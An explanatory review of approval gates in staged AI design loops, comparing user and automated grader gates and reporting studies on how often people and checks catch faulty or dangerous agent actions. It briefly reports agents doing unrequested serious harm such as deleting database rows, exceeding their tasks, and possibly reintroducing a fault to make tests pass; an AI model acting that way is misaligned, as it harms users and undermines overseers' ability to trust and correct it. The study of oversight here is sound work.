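# User approval and automated grading in multi-stage AI design loops

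## The staged design loop and the decision at each gate

In a multi-stage design loop, an AI system builds something in steps, called stages, such as a computer program, a scientific experiment or a long document. At the end of each stage, the system offers a proposal, which might be a list of requirements, a plan or a piece of code. The proposal then goes through a gate, where either the user or a grader can decide to accept it, reject it or send it back for changes. The user is the person who wants the design, and a grader is an automated judge, such as a set of tests or a second AI model. An accepted proposal becomes the input to the next stage.

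Software has the most developed examples. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes a common four-phase workflow for programming with AI assistants, in which the product of each phase constrains the next and a person reviews the work at every checkpoint. Amazon's programming tool Kiro works similarly. In its *Requirements-First Workflow*, Kiro writes a requirements file and waits for the user to confirm it, does the same with a technical design and a task list, and only then writes code. In research, *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that takes a person's research idea through literature review, planning, data preparation, experiments and a written report.

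### Once round the loop

A turn of the loop starts when the AI system generates a proposal and presents it to whoever will judge it. A judge who sees only a summary, or only the text of one command, cannot catch a fault in anything left out. The judge then compares the proposal with a standard, which may be a written document from an earlier stage, a test suite (small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones), or the user's own idea of what the thing should do.

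The next step is to decide whether to approve the proposal. In the supervised mode of Schmidgall and colleagues' system, a person reviews the work at the end of each task and either lets the system proceed or has it repeat the task with notes, for instance that the literature review left out a particular paper. When a proposal is approved, the loop commits it, which means recording it as settled. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) studied a loop for a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands. In that loop, the record is a status field in each planning document. The field may change only after the user has approved in words, and the next stage may not begin until it has changed.

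Finally, the accepted proposal passes to the next stage, which takes it as given. A research plan in *Agent Laboratory*, for example, serves as the instructions for everything after it. A fault missed at an early gate becomes part of the standard for judging later work, unlike one missed in a review of the finished product. For this reason, later stages can amplify early errors, as Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of AI systems across the whole course of a research project. Work can also return to an earlier stage. Peer reviewers' criticism may send a project back for more experiments, and a Kiro user who edits the requirements late can have the tool update the design and tasks to match.

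### A clinic's reminders

An invented example shows how a fault can pass from one stage to the next. A clinic in Denver asks an AI system for a service that texts patients before their appointments. The system works in three stages: requirements, plan and code. It proposes a requirement that the service send each patient a message at 09:00 server time on the day before the appointment. The server uses Coordinated Universal Time, as many servers do, so the messages would go out at 2 a.m. Denver time in winter and 3 a.m. in summer. Nobody objects to the requirement, so the plan schedules a job for 09:00 on the server's clock, and the code runs it. The AI system has written its tests from the requirements, so they set the server's clock to 09:00 and check that a message goes out, and they all pass.

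A grader that checks the code against the requirements will approve it, and by that standard the grader is right. Further tests based on the same requirements would also pass. The clinic's manager could have caught the fault at the first gate by noticing the words "server time" and asking which time zone nine o'clock referred to, but a manager who has never thought about server clocks may miss the phrase. By the third gate, the manager is less likely to catch the fault because it is now one unremarkable line in a scheduling file.

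*TDD-Agent* (2026) reports a similar problem in a real coding system, which writes its own tests and uses the results to revise both the tests and the code. In most of its failures, the final program passed the system's own tests but failed the project's tests, which the system had not seen. In both this case and the clinic example, the tests contain the same mistake as the code, so they don't catch it. The clinic's tests accurately reflect a bad requirement, whereas the coding system's tests left out part of the required behaviour.

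### Who decides

At a user gate, the person who wants the design makes the decision, and each stage requires them to know different things. Kiro's users are asked to check the requirements for missing scenarios and, at the next stage, to validate the choice of technology. The clinic's manager can judge the requirements better than anyone else available, but probably can't judge the technology well.

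At a grader gate, the decision depends on a verdict or score, without human involvement. Schmidgall and colleagues' system has such a gate inside its experiment stage. A new program must first run without errors, and if it fails, the system tries up to three times to repair it. A language model then scores the program from 0 to 1 on how closely its code and output follow the research plan. Later attempts start from a small pool of high-scoring programs. Because the plan is the standard, a mistake in the plan does not lower a program's score.

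The user and an automated grader can also share approval. In the workflow that Abdo and Brom studied, a separate AI reviewer reads each document before the user does and checks it for a fixed list of defects for that stage. The main agent must fix whatever the reviewer marks as blocking. The user then receives the document with the remaining findings and decides whether to approve it. In the four projects with surviving reports, the first review found at least one blocking fault in 15 of 20 documents, including every specification. The most common blocking faults in specifications were unproven technical claims and subjective acceptance criteria. The clinic's requirement would pass a check for subjective criteria because 09:00 server time is exact. Another option is escalation, in which a grader decides the ordinary cases and passes the others to a person. Some products let the user choose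 the arrangement. Kiro's *Quick Spec*, for example, describes a mode that goes through the same documents without gates.

Engineers faced this choice long before AI systems wrote plans. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out a ten-level scale of automation for controlling underwater vehicles. At the lowest level, the person makes every decision. Around the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves; one level higher, it acts unless the person stops it within a set time. At the highest level, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) refined the idea by separating four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out). They observed that one system can be highly automatic in some functions and manual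 in others. A design loop with user gates fits that description, since the machine drafts almost everything and a person chooses what goes forward.

The scale is still in use. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) relates its five levels of AI autonomy to ranges on it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a newer scale based on the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It lists how to prevent "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" as an unsolved problem for the approver role. A level on any of these scales specifies who decides but not how well they decide, so two systems that both require a person's approval may let through very different numbers of faults.

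### Permission and quality

The decision at a gate may be whether an action is permitted, meaning that the user has authorised it and it is safe to carry out. It may also be whether a proposal is good, meaning that it is correct, well made and what the user wants. Evidence about one question does not settle the other, though discussions of "human approval" often conflate them.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the main example of the permission question. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before taking risky steps. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced an automated check that replaces most of these prompts and is meant to catch actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. To compare the check with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Once in each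 session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these 1,053 commands, and the automated check blocked 937 of them. The testers might have taken more care if they had been working on their own projects.

The best example for the quality question comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and its grader accepts a code change if it passes the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 changes by AI agents without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. Most of the changes had passed the tests, but roughly half of those were not good enough to merge, even after an adjustment for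 the maintainers' own inconsistency. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to revise their work after review, so the rejection rate may well be lower for current agents that can.

Anthropic's and METR's experiments tested gates that check for different things, so their results do not conflict, even though Anthropic's alone might suggest that automated gates beat people and METR's alone that they are far too lenient. A program can often recognise a dangerous command from its text or from facts it can look up, such as whether a code repository is public, but neither source shows what the clinic wants from its reminders. Saving the faulty reminder code in the clinic's own project is local and reversible,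 so a permission check ought to allow it, even though patients' phones will still buzz at two in the morning. Conversely, a sound repair might involve deleting an old table of appointments that nobody has authorised the agent to touch. Users also treat the two kinds of request differently, rejecting 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests by Anthropic's figures.

The workflow in Abdo and Brom's study checks the same work for both defects and permission. An AI reviewer looks for defects in documents, and a separate permission check compares the files that changed with the files that the tasks had declared. The permission check raised a flag 11 times in 247, and a file-syncing program running in the background caused six of those flags. A clean result would not have shown whether the program being built was any good.

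### Counting a gate's errors

A gate makes a false approval when it approves a faulty proposal, and a false rejection when it rejects a sound one. Its catch rate is the share of faulty proposals it rejects. The numbers below are invented for a gate that receives 100 proposals, ten of them faulty.

| | Gate approves | Gate rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals | 88 | 2 (false rejections) | 90 |
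| Faulty proposals | 4 (false approvals) | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

This gate rejects 6 of 10 faulty proposals (60%) and 2 of 90 sound ones (about 2%). Of the 92 proposals that reach the next stage, 4 are faulty.

The approval rate is 92%, and on its own that number reveals almost nothing about the gate. A gate that rejected eight proposals drawn by lot would have the same approval rate and would catch, on average, fewer than one of the ten faults. If *f* is the share of proposals that are faulty, *c* the catch rate and *r* the share of sound proposals that the gate rejects, then

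approval rate = (1 − *f*)(1 − *r*) + *f*(1 − *c*).

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It takes this high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone cannot show how often users refuse dangerous commands, because it also depends on how many commands are dangerous and how often users refuse safe ones. If 3% of commands were dangerous and users refused exactly those, the approval rate would be 97%. It would also be 97% if 20% were dangerous and users refused 15% of those and no safe ones.

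To separate such cases, an investigator has to know which proposals were faulty, and the simplest way to know is to plant the faults. The experiment with the swapped prompts did this, so it is much more informative than the 97% figure. The catch rates were 13.6% for the testers and 89% for the automated check. A catch rate should be reported with a false-rejection rate, because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones but make the agent useless.

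When nobody has planted the faults, a study needs another judgement to treat as correct. METR used the maintainers' decisions, so a change that passed the tests but that a maintainer rejected counts as a false approval by the tests. To look for false rejections, METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found one problem on which the tests had rejected valid work. But the maintainers' decisions are inconsistent. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes they reviewed that their projects had already merged. METR therefore divides each agent's score by 68%, so an agent whose changes the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

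Abdo and Brom had no such standard. Their AI reviewer produced 75 blocking findings in 111 reports, and they say they cannot tell how many of these were real defects or how many defects the reviewer missed. The reviewer's catch rate therefore cannot be calculated from these findings.

The standard for a sound proposal also determines where the clinic's code belongs in the table. The grader's approval is correct if a proposal only has to meet the written requirements, but it is a false approval if the proposal has to do what the clinic wanted.

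## What a user's acceptance or rejection does to the loop

A user gate consists of what the user sees, the answers the user can give, and what each answer does to the loop's state. The state is the loop's record of which proposals are settled and what the system should do next. Two products can both offer "human approval" even if one lets the user change a design and the other only lets the user accept or reject it.

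### What the user sees

The gate may show the full proposal, a summary, or only the differences from the previous version. The full proposal leaves nothing out but takes longest to read. A summary is quicker, but if the AI system writes it, it may omit a detail that the system didn't recognize as important. For example, a summary of the clinic's requirement might read "texts patients at 9 a.m. the day before", which sounds right, so the user may not notice the fault.

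A list of differences between versions helps a user check that the system made a requested change, but it omits mistakes carried over from earlier versions. If the clinic's manager overlooks the words "server time" in the first version and asks for a friendlier message, the list for the second version will show the new message but not the unchanged reference to server time.

Kiro's requirements and design documents have a Review button that opens a view where the user can comment on exact passages and send all the comments at once. Agent Laboratory shows the user the output of the stage that just ended, such as a literature summary. When Schmidgall and colleagues asked users how to improve the system, the suggestions included better ways to inspect intermediate results.

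### What each answer does

Most user gates offer some of these answers:

| Answer | Effect on the record | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The loop commits the proposal | The next stage builds on it |
| Reject | The stage stays unsettled | The system tries again or stops |
| Reject with notes | The stage stays unsettled, and the notes join the system's instructions | The system tries again with the notes |
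| Edit | The loop commits the user's version | The next stage builds on the edited version |
| Take over | The user's own work replaces the proposal | The user finishes the stage and may then hand back control |

Toolkits for building agents have similar lists. Classmethod's *I tried out the Human in the Loop handler for Strands Agents* names four kinds of intervention in one such toolkit: deny, guide, confirm and transform. A user can also take over by stopping the system in the middle of a stage. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles among their ten for managing the risks of AI agents.

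An edit only works if later stages receive it. In the process described in Amazon Web Services' *re:Invent 2025*, an account of a conference session, the reviewer can change a value in the stored state, and the next step takes the corrected value as its input. The reviewer can also replace the tool the agent chose.

A user may also want to change something that was accepted at an earlier gate. They can roll back, which returns to an earlier version and discards what the system has built on it, or branch, which keeps the current version and starts another from the earlier one. Suppose the clinic's manager notices the 2 a.m. messages at the third gate. Correcting only the code would make the tests fail, because the system wrote the tests from the faulty requirement. An agent instructed to make the tests pass might then put the fault back. The manager needs to roll back to the requirement, correct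 it, and have the system redo the plan, the code and the tests. Rolling back restores only what the loop controls, so it can't recall texts that have already been sent.

Kiro's gates accept feedback of any length. After reading the technical design, the user can explain how to rethink it or, as Kiro suggests, just type "LGTM" ("looks good to me") to move on. After an "LGTM", the loop proceeds the same way whether the user studied the design for an hour or never opened it.

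If nobody answers, the simplest rule is for the loop to wait. In Step Functions, an AWS service for running multi-step processes, the reviewer decides in an approval application, which then reports success or failure to the process, along with a token that identifies the task. Another rule is to set a deadline and treat silence as a rejection or, as on one level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, as an approval. Treating silence as approval keeps the work moving, but it also approves every proposal whose deadline passes while the user is on holiday. Waiting is also risky because the facts behind a proposal can change. If the clinic's manager approves a plan after two weeks away, someone else may have rewritten the scheduling file in the meantime, so the system should check that the plan still fits.

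### Confirmation and return of control

Amazon Bedrock Agents, an AWS service for building AI agents, has two kinds of gate that differ mainly in the responses they allow. With user confirmation, the agent pauses before it runs a function. It sends the function's name and parameter values to the application, which asks the user for a yes or no. With return of control, the agent hands the function call itself to the application, which can show it to a user, run checks on it, change the parameters or reject it.

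AWS demonstrates user confirmation and return of control with an assistant that helps employees request time off. Suppose the assistant prepares a request for Monday to Friday, but the employee wants to be back at work on Friday. With user confirmation, the employee has to say no, explain the mistake and wait for a new request, which may contain a different mistake. With return of control, the application can display the dates in a form, where the employee changes the last day and submits the request.

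A yes or no is often enough for the permission question. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* presents confirmation as a safeguard against prompt injection, malicious instructions hidden in text the agent reads. A user who asked about holidays and sees a request to delete files only needs to refuse. On the quality question, proposals are often mostly right, so a yes-or-no gate makes the user either approve a known flaw or send back the good parts with the bad.

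AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information* describes returning control to the developer's application. The developer could have the application run automated checks without consulting the user, so return of control does not guarantee that a person sees anything.

### Agent Laboratory's checkpoints

Agent Laboratory's checkpoints fall between these two forms because the user can send work back with notes, but the procedure does not include direct editing.

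In early 2025, Schmidgall and colleagues compared this "co-pilot" mode with an autonomous mode, in which a person supplies the research idea and the system does everything else. In autonomous mode, the system wrote 15 papers, one for each combination of five research questions and three language models. One question was whether language models are sensitive to word order in multiple-choice tests. Ten PhD students reviewed three papers each. In co-pilot mode, each researcher guided the system through two papers, one on their own topic and one on a question from the same five. External reviewers scored these papers by the criteria of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

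The co-pilot papers averaged 4.38 out of 10 overall and the autonomous papers 3.8. Both averages were well below the 5.85 for papers NeurIPS accepted in 2024. The checkpoints seem to have helped most with technical quality, where the average rose from 2.0 to 2.75 out of 4. The scores for significance and contribution barely changed.

Part of the gain in technical quality comes from the choice of baseline. The autonomous average covers all three language models, while the co-pilot papers relied almost entirely on OpenAI's o1-mini. Its autonomous papers scored 2.3 for quality, so the gain for the same model is about 0.45, not 0.75. The overall comparison is not affected, because o1-mini's autonomous papers averaged 3.8, the same as the three models together. But the experiment was probably very small, since the co-pilot averages for each type of topic all fall on exact quarter points, as they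 would with four researchers. With so few papers, the overall difference of 0.58 could be due to chance or to a lenient reviewer.

The users rated their own papers lower than the external reviewers did, at 4.13 out of 10. On a separate five-point scale, they gave the experiments 2.38 and the usefulness of the tool 3.75, whereas the students who reviewed o1-mini's autonomous papers had given 3.2 and 4.3. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the difficulty of getting the agents to do exactly what a researcher had in mind. Some of the gap may reflect the users' higher expectations, since the students had no plan of their own to compare the finished papers with. Being limited to notes may also have frustrated users who could see exactly what they wanted to change. Even so, they rated the system 4.0 out of 5 for ease of use and 3.75 for how likely they were to keep using it.

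### Finding out what one wants

Control matters to users even when a proposal contains no errors. Two correct designs can suit different people, and only the clinic can say whether it would rather text patients the day before or phone them that morning. Professional designers have another reason to want control. *The role of large language models in UI/UX design* (Ahmed and Imran, 2025) mentions an earlier survey of 46 articles that raised concerns about AI reducing designers' creative autonomy.

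Users also discover what they want by reacting to proposals. For *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design*, Jackson, Cha and colleagues (2026) observed 18 pairs of software professionals designing a mobile app to help students find bicycle parking on a university campus. Participants averaged 11 years of experience. Each pair had a requirements document, up to 90 minutes and the option of using a chatbot. Two pairs did not use it for the design itself, five used it mainly to look things up, eight had it generate parts of the design, and three had it produce the whole design document.

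The pairs rarely accepted the chatbot's work unchanged. One pair kept three of the ten quality requirements it suggested. Another noticed that a proposed interface between parts of the app had no place for a photo, and added one. Reviewing the proposals also changed the pairs' own ideas. One pair realised they could use Google Maps instead of building something themselves, and another decided to make part of their design more general. One participant said the chatbot had caught things they had missed.

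Some edits carried over into later work. One pair edited a data model the chatbot had generated, then asked it to design the app's interfaces around the edited version. But only four pairs told the chatbot about constraints or decisions they had settled outside the conversation. In a design loop, an edit that stays in the user's notes will not affect the next proposal.

Seeing a proposal early can also narrow the search. Jackson and colleagues found that the chatbot's first answer tended to anchor the design, and only three pairs asked for alternatives, either by repeating a request or by clearing the conversation and starting again. A gate that shows one proposal at a time may have the same effect, since the user has nothing to compare it with. Branching into several versions would help, but someone then has to reconcile them. In one pair, the partners used separate copies of the chatbot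 until their designs began to diverge, then went back to sharing one.

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the chatbot improved the designs. The sessions took place between September 2023 and February 2024 and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than current models. The participants may have checked its work closely because it made so many mistakes, and people who work with a better model may check less.

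### What a rejection tells the system

A rejection without comment shows that something is wrong but not what. Suppose the clinic's manager rejects the reminder requirement this way. The manager might object to the hour, the day, the use of text messages or the wording. If exactly one of the four is wrong and the system tries changing each in turn, in random order, the manager will review an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 new versions before the right element changes. With *n* possible faults, the average is (*n* + 1) / 2. This estimate is optimistic, because the system may choose the wrong replacement for the faulty element. A note such as "nine o'clock in Denver" could let the system correct the requirement in one attempt.

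A vague reason can lead to the wrong change, though. If the manager writes "too early", the system may move the message to 10:00 server time without fixing the real fault. The user also has to indicate how widely a reason applies. Kiro, for example, often puts test writing at the end of its task list. A user who prefers to write tests first can ask for a change to the current list, or put the preference in a steering file, which holds standing instructions. With the file, the user doesn't have to repeat the objection on every project.

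In *DesignerlyLoop*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to make it easier to reject just one part of a proposal. They first interviewed eight designers and watched three of them work with GPT-4. The designers could not identify which step in the model's reasoning had departed from their intent, so they had to accept or reject its output as a whole. One said that changing a single assumption midway meant either accepting the entire chain of reasoning or starting over.

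Wang and colleagues built a system with two canvases. One holds the designer's goals and constraints. The other breaks the model's work on one goal or constraint into a chain of steps, which the designer can rewrite, delete, reorder or regenerate before sending the result back to the first canvas. The model writes the chain on request, so it may not match how the model would otherwise have reached its answer. The chain is useful in practice because it turns one large proposal into several small ones.

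Wang and colleagues then recruited 20 designers to work on open-ended problems, such as how to improve people's experience of waiting in public places. Each designer worked on one problem for 30 minutes with DesignerlyLoop and 30 minutes with a simpler diagramming tool. Both tools used the same language model, but only DesignerlyLoop had the editable chain of steps. Half the designers started with each tool.

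The designers reported more control with DesignerlyLoop than with the simpler tool (average scores of 16.2 and 13.5) and more trust in the AI (15.9 and 12.6). One said deleting the AI's outputs was also a way of understanding them. Experts rated the DesignerlyLoop designs higher for usefulness and overall quality. The designers also thought their ideas were more novel, but Wang and colleagues report no significant gain in the experts' novelty ratings.

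These results support giving users finer control in early design work, with some reservations. The experts judged descriptions of unbuilt concepts, and their usefulness score depended on guesses about how many people would use a design and how often. The experiment also had no planted faults, so the higher trust could mean that the designers understood the model's proposals better or that they had become less careful with them.

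### What a user gate costs

Every user gate pauses the loop until a person has noticed the request, remembered the project, read the proposal and decided. With o1-mini, a full run of Agent Laboratory took about an hour of machine time on average, divided unevenly among seven subtasks. The literature review and the research plan took about a minute each, data preparation eight minutes, the experiments 35 minutes and the report 14. A user in co-pilot mode would therefore face two decisions in the first few minutes and then spend most of the hour waiting, with too little time between some checkpoints to get much else done. A user who left during the experiments and came back two hours later would more than double the length of the run.

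Some rejections also add far more time than others. Based on the timings, repeating the literature review would take about another minute, while repeating the experiments would take more than half an hour. An average run with o1-mini cost only $7.51 in computing, so the user's time was probably the larger expense.

Reviewing a plan is a burden because the reviewer has to work out why each part is there, which the person who wrote it already knows. In Wang and colleagues' preliminary sessions, three designers spent 40% to 60% of their time asking follow-up questions to reconstruct the reasoning behind the model's suggestions. One of them spent 12 minutes of a 30-minute session reminding the model of requirements and constraints. The sample is small and the study was meant to find problems with chatbots, but the sessions show how reviewing can use up the time that the AI system saves.

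In Jackson and colleagues' study, one of the participants who did not use the chatbot doubted that explaining the problem to it would be faster than solving the problem. Another participant expected to use it early in a design but thought it would be more efficient to do small, complicated details by hand. Others welcomed a flawed first draft because it let them focus on improving it.

More detailed control does not necessarily make the work more tiring. Designers reported slightly less mental strain with DesignerlyLoop than with the simpler tool, though the difference was not statistically significant. One designer warned that exploring many branches suits early ideas better than work that must converge quickly. Kiro similarly recommends its mode without approval gates for well-understood features. Users who already know what they want have less to learn from reviewing each stage, but they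 may still miss a fault if they skip the review.

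## How often people catch faults in what they approve

An approval gate is a good use of a user's time only if the user notices faults there, and people often don't. The clearest evidence is an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, in which testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated check blocked 89%.

### The swapped prompts

The testers were paid professionals in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. The swap changed only the prompt's text, so approving it did no damage.

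The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused 6 that the check allowed. Subtraction gives the remaining cells of this table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked. This suggests that people and the check did not notice different kinds of danger. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

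Testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Testers saw one swapped prompt each, so the two percentages come from different people. Some of the drop may be because people who click quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt.

The setting may have made the testers careless. They had no project of their own to lose, and anyone who assumed the test environment was disposable had little reason to refuse a destructive command. But people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and real dangers are often less obvious than these were. Anthropic gives no false-rejection rates for the experiment.

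The company had an interest in the result. Its August 7 article reporting the figures also announced that the check would be the default for most individual and team plans from August 14, so an independent repetition would be valuable. More careful testers would probably narrow the gap, but they would have to catch more than six times as many commands to close it.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, where users did have something at stake. It looked only at sessions that its safety system had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These results are consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands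 by hand may have been doing riskier work.

All of this evidence is about granting permission. People could be better or worse at catching faults in a design, because a fault like the clinic's "server time" doesn't look like a threat the way a dangerous command does.

### Prompts and plans

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, so they don't approve everything an agent shows them. The difference could have several causes.

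Users see plans less often than command prompts, and each plan they approve covers more work. Approving a bad plan may lose a user an afternoon's work, whereas most commands are routine. Plans also give users more to disagree with. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that abstract plans and lists of file changes give users the most information, while most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Plans may also deserve rejection more often, because an agent can easily misunderstand what a user wants. Once the user has agreed to a plan, most of the commands that carry it out will be acceptable.

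The 39% figure measures how often users reject plans, so it doesn't show how many bad plans they miss. Some rejections don't reflect a fault in the plan, because a user may read a good plan and think of something better.

Users can't catch faults in commands they have told the agent to run without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules covered a whole programming language, which in practice lets almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. If a user catches 14% of the dangerous commands they review but has exempted half of all dangerous commands from review, they catch 7% overall.

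*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run.

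### Studies with higher catch rates

People do much better in some other experiments. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 agent actions each, half of them unsafe. Many of the unsafe actions looked harmless on their own. In one, a user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

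Each volunteer used one of four displays. Those who saw only a short description caught 45% of the unsafe actions. Those who saw the exact details of the action caught 57%, and those who saw the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps caught 68%. Volunteers caught 76% when the display reorganised the same facts around the action's consequence, for example by stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows.

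People took longer to decide and refused more safe actions with the better displays. Between the short description and the consequence display, the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and refusals of safe actions rose from 8% to 14%. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe actions with the consequence display than with the log, but this difference may be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people missed 7 of 30 with either display.

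*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. The 34 people who approved every action individually allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required and blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond it, taking about eight seconds per decision.

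Their answers varied with the action. Only 21% allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Many users would welcome that call, so some of the approvals Yan counted as false may be decisions the user would stand by.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well employees of a large technology company could review a web-browsing agent's work on longer tasks. Twelve people first ran tasks with the agent's ordinary display, which lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

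In a second study, 12 people judged finished answers using three new displays. They spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, 52% with a written justification linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The questions differed between displays, so their difficulty may explain part of the variation.

| Study | What people judged | Share faulty | Catch rate | Sound items not accepted |
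|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Commands from a coding agent | One planted per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Actions in office tasks | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence display | Actions in office tasks | 50% | 76% | 14% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Actions in a simulated day | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Answers from a web agent | 67% | 39–65% | 0–17% |

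In the studies with higher catch rates, reviewing was the participants' only task, faults were common and sessions were short. In Anthropic's study, the prompts interrupted other work, and each tester saw a single planted danger among possibly dozens of ordinary requests. Everyday use of an agent is closer to Anthropic's conditions. The other studies are better evidence of what people can catch when they are paying attention.

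The evidence on code is less direct. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the original code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Practitioners looked at the labelled passages for up to 60% longer, but their eye movements gave no sign that they read them more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure how many faults the practitioners found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped them find more.

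Giving people an AI review doesn't necessarily help them catch serious faults either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an earlier controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews of the code they were checking. They found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Their involvement helped repair imperfect plans and errors in carrying them out. But plausible plans misled them into trusting wrong results, and in some tasks they made the plan worse. Users can introduce a fault by editing a sound plan, whereas refusing a safe command usually just delays the work.

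### Why people miss faults

One cause of missed faults is approval fatigue, the loss of scrutiny that comes with repeated requests. Each approval that turns out fine makes the next one feel more like a formality, until the user clicks only to dismiss the prompt. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate was lower after 50 prompts, which is consistent with fatigue.

However, people may not check requests more carefully when they receive fewer of them. Yan had a second group of 35 people write standing rules before the simulated day began. For each of four categories, including spending money and deleting things, they chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask, or must never act. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the share of actions beyond the task that this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower.

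The group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel the assistant was already under control. Yan recruited some members of this group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a suggestion because an automated system made it, can affect even the first request of the day. It may help explain why testers missed five in six dangerous commands before they had time to tire. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible list of steps shows that the agent had a good approach, but the agent may still have carried out a step incorrectly.

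Professionals take similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large company. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A developer who did this would approve the clinic's reminder service, because all its tests pass.

Careful review can feel pointless when dangerous commands are rare. If one command in 200 is dangerous and each takes 15 seconds to read properly, a user would read for 50 minutes, on average, per dangerous command. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners reported that how closely they watched an agent depended on the risk, their trust in it, the time they had and how tired they were. Skimming is sensible after a long run of good proposals, but it leaves the user unprepared for a bad one.

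*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became less willing to grant permissions when agents made errors. As agents improve, users will see fewer errors and may catch a smaller share of those that remain. The number of false approvals can still fall. For example, if 10% of proposals are faulty and the user catches 60% of them, 4% of all proposals are false approvals. If 2% are faulty and the user catches only 20%, the figure is 1.6%.

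Loss of practice is the slowest of these causes to take effect. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about its current state. They must still handle the rare, difficult cases, for which they are least prepared. A developer who has written no scheduling code for two years may still have to notice that a job runs on the wrong clock.

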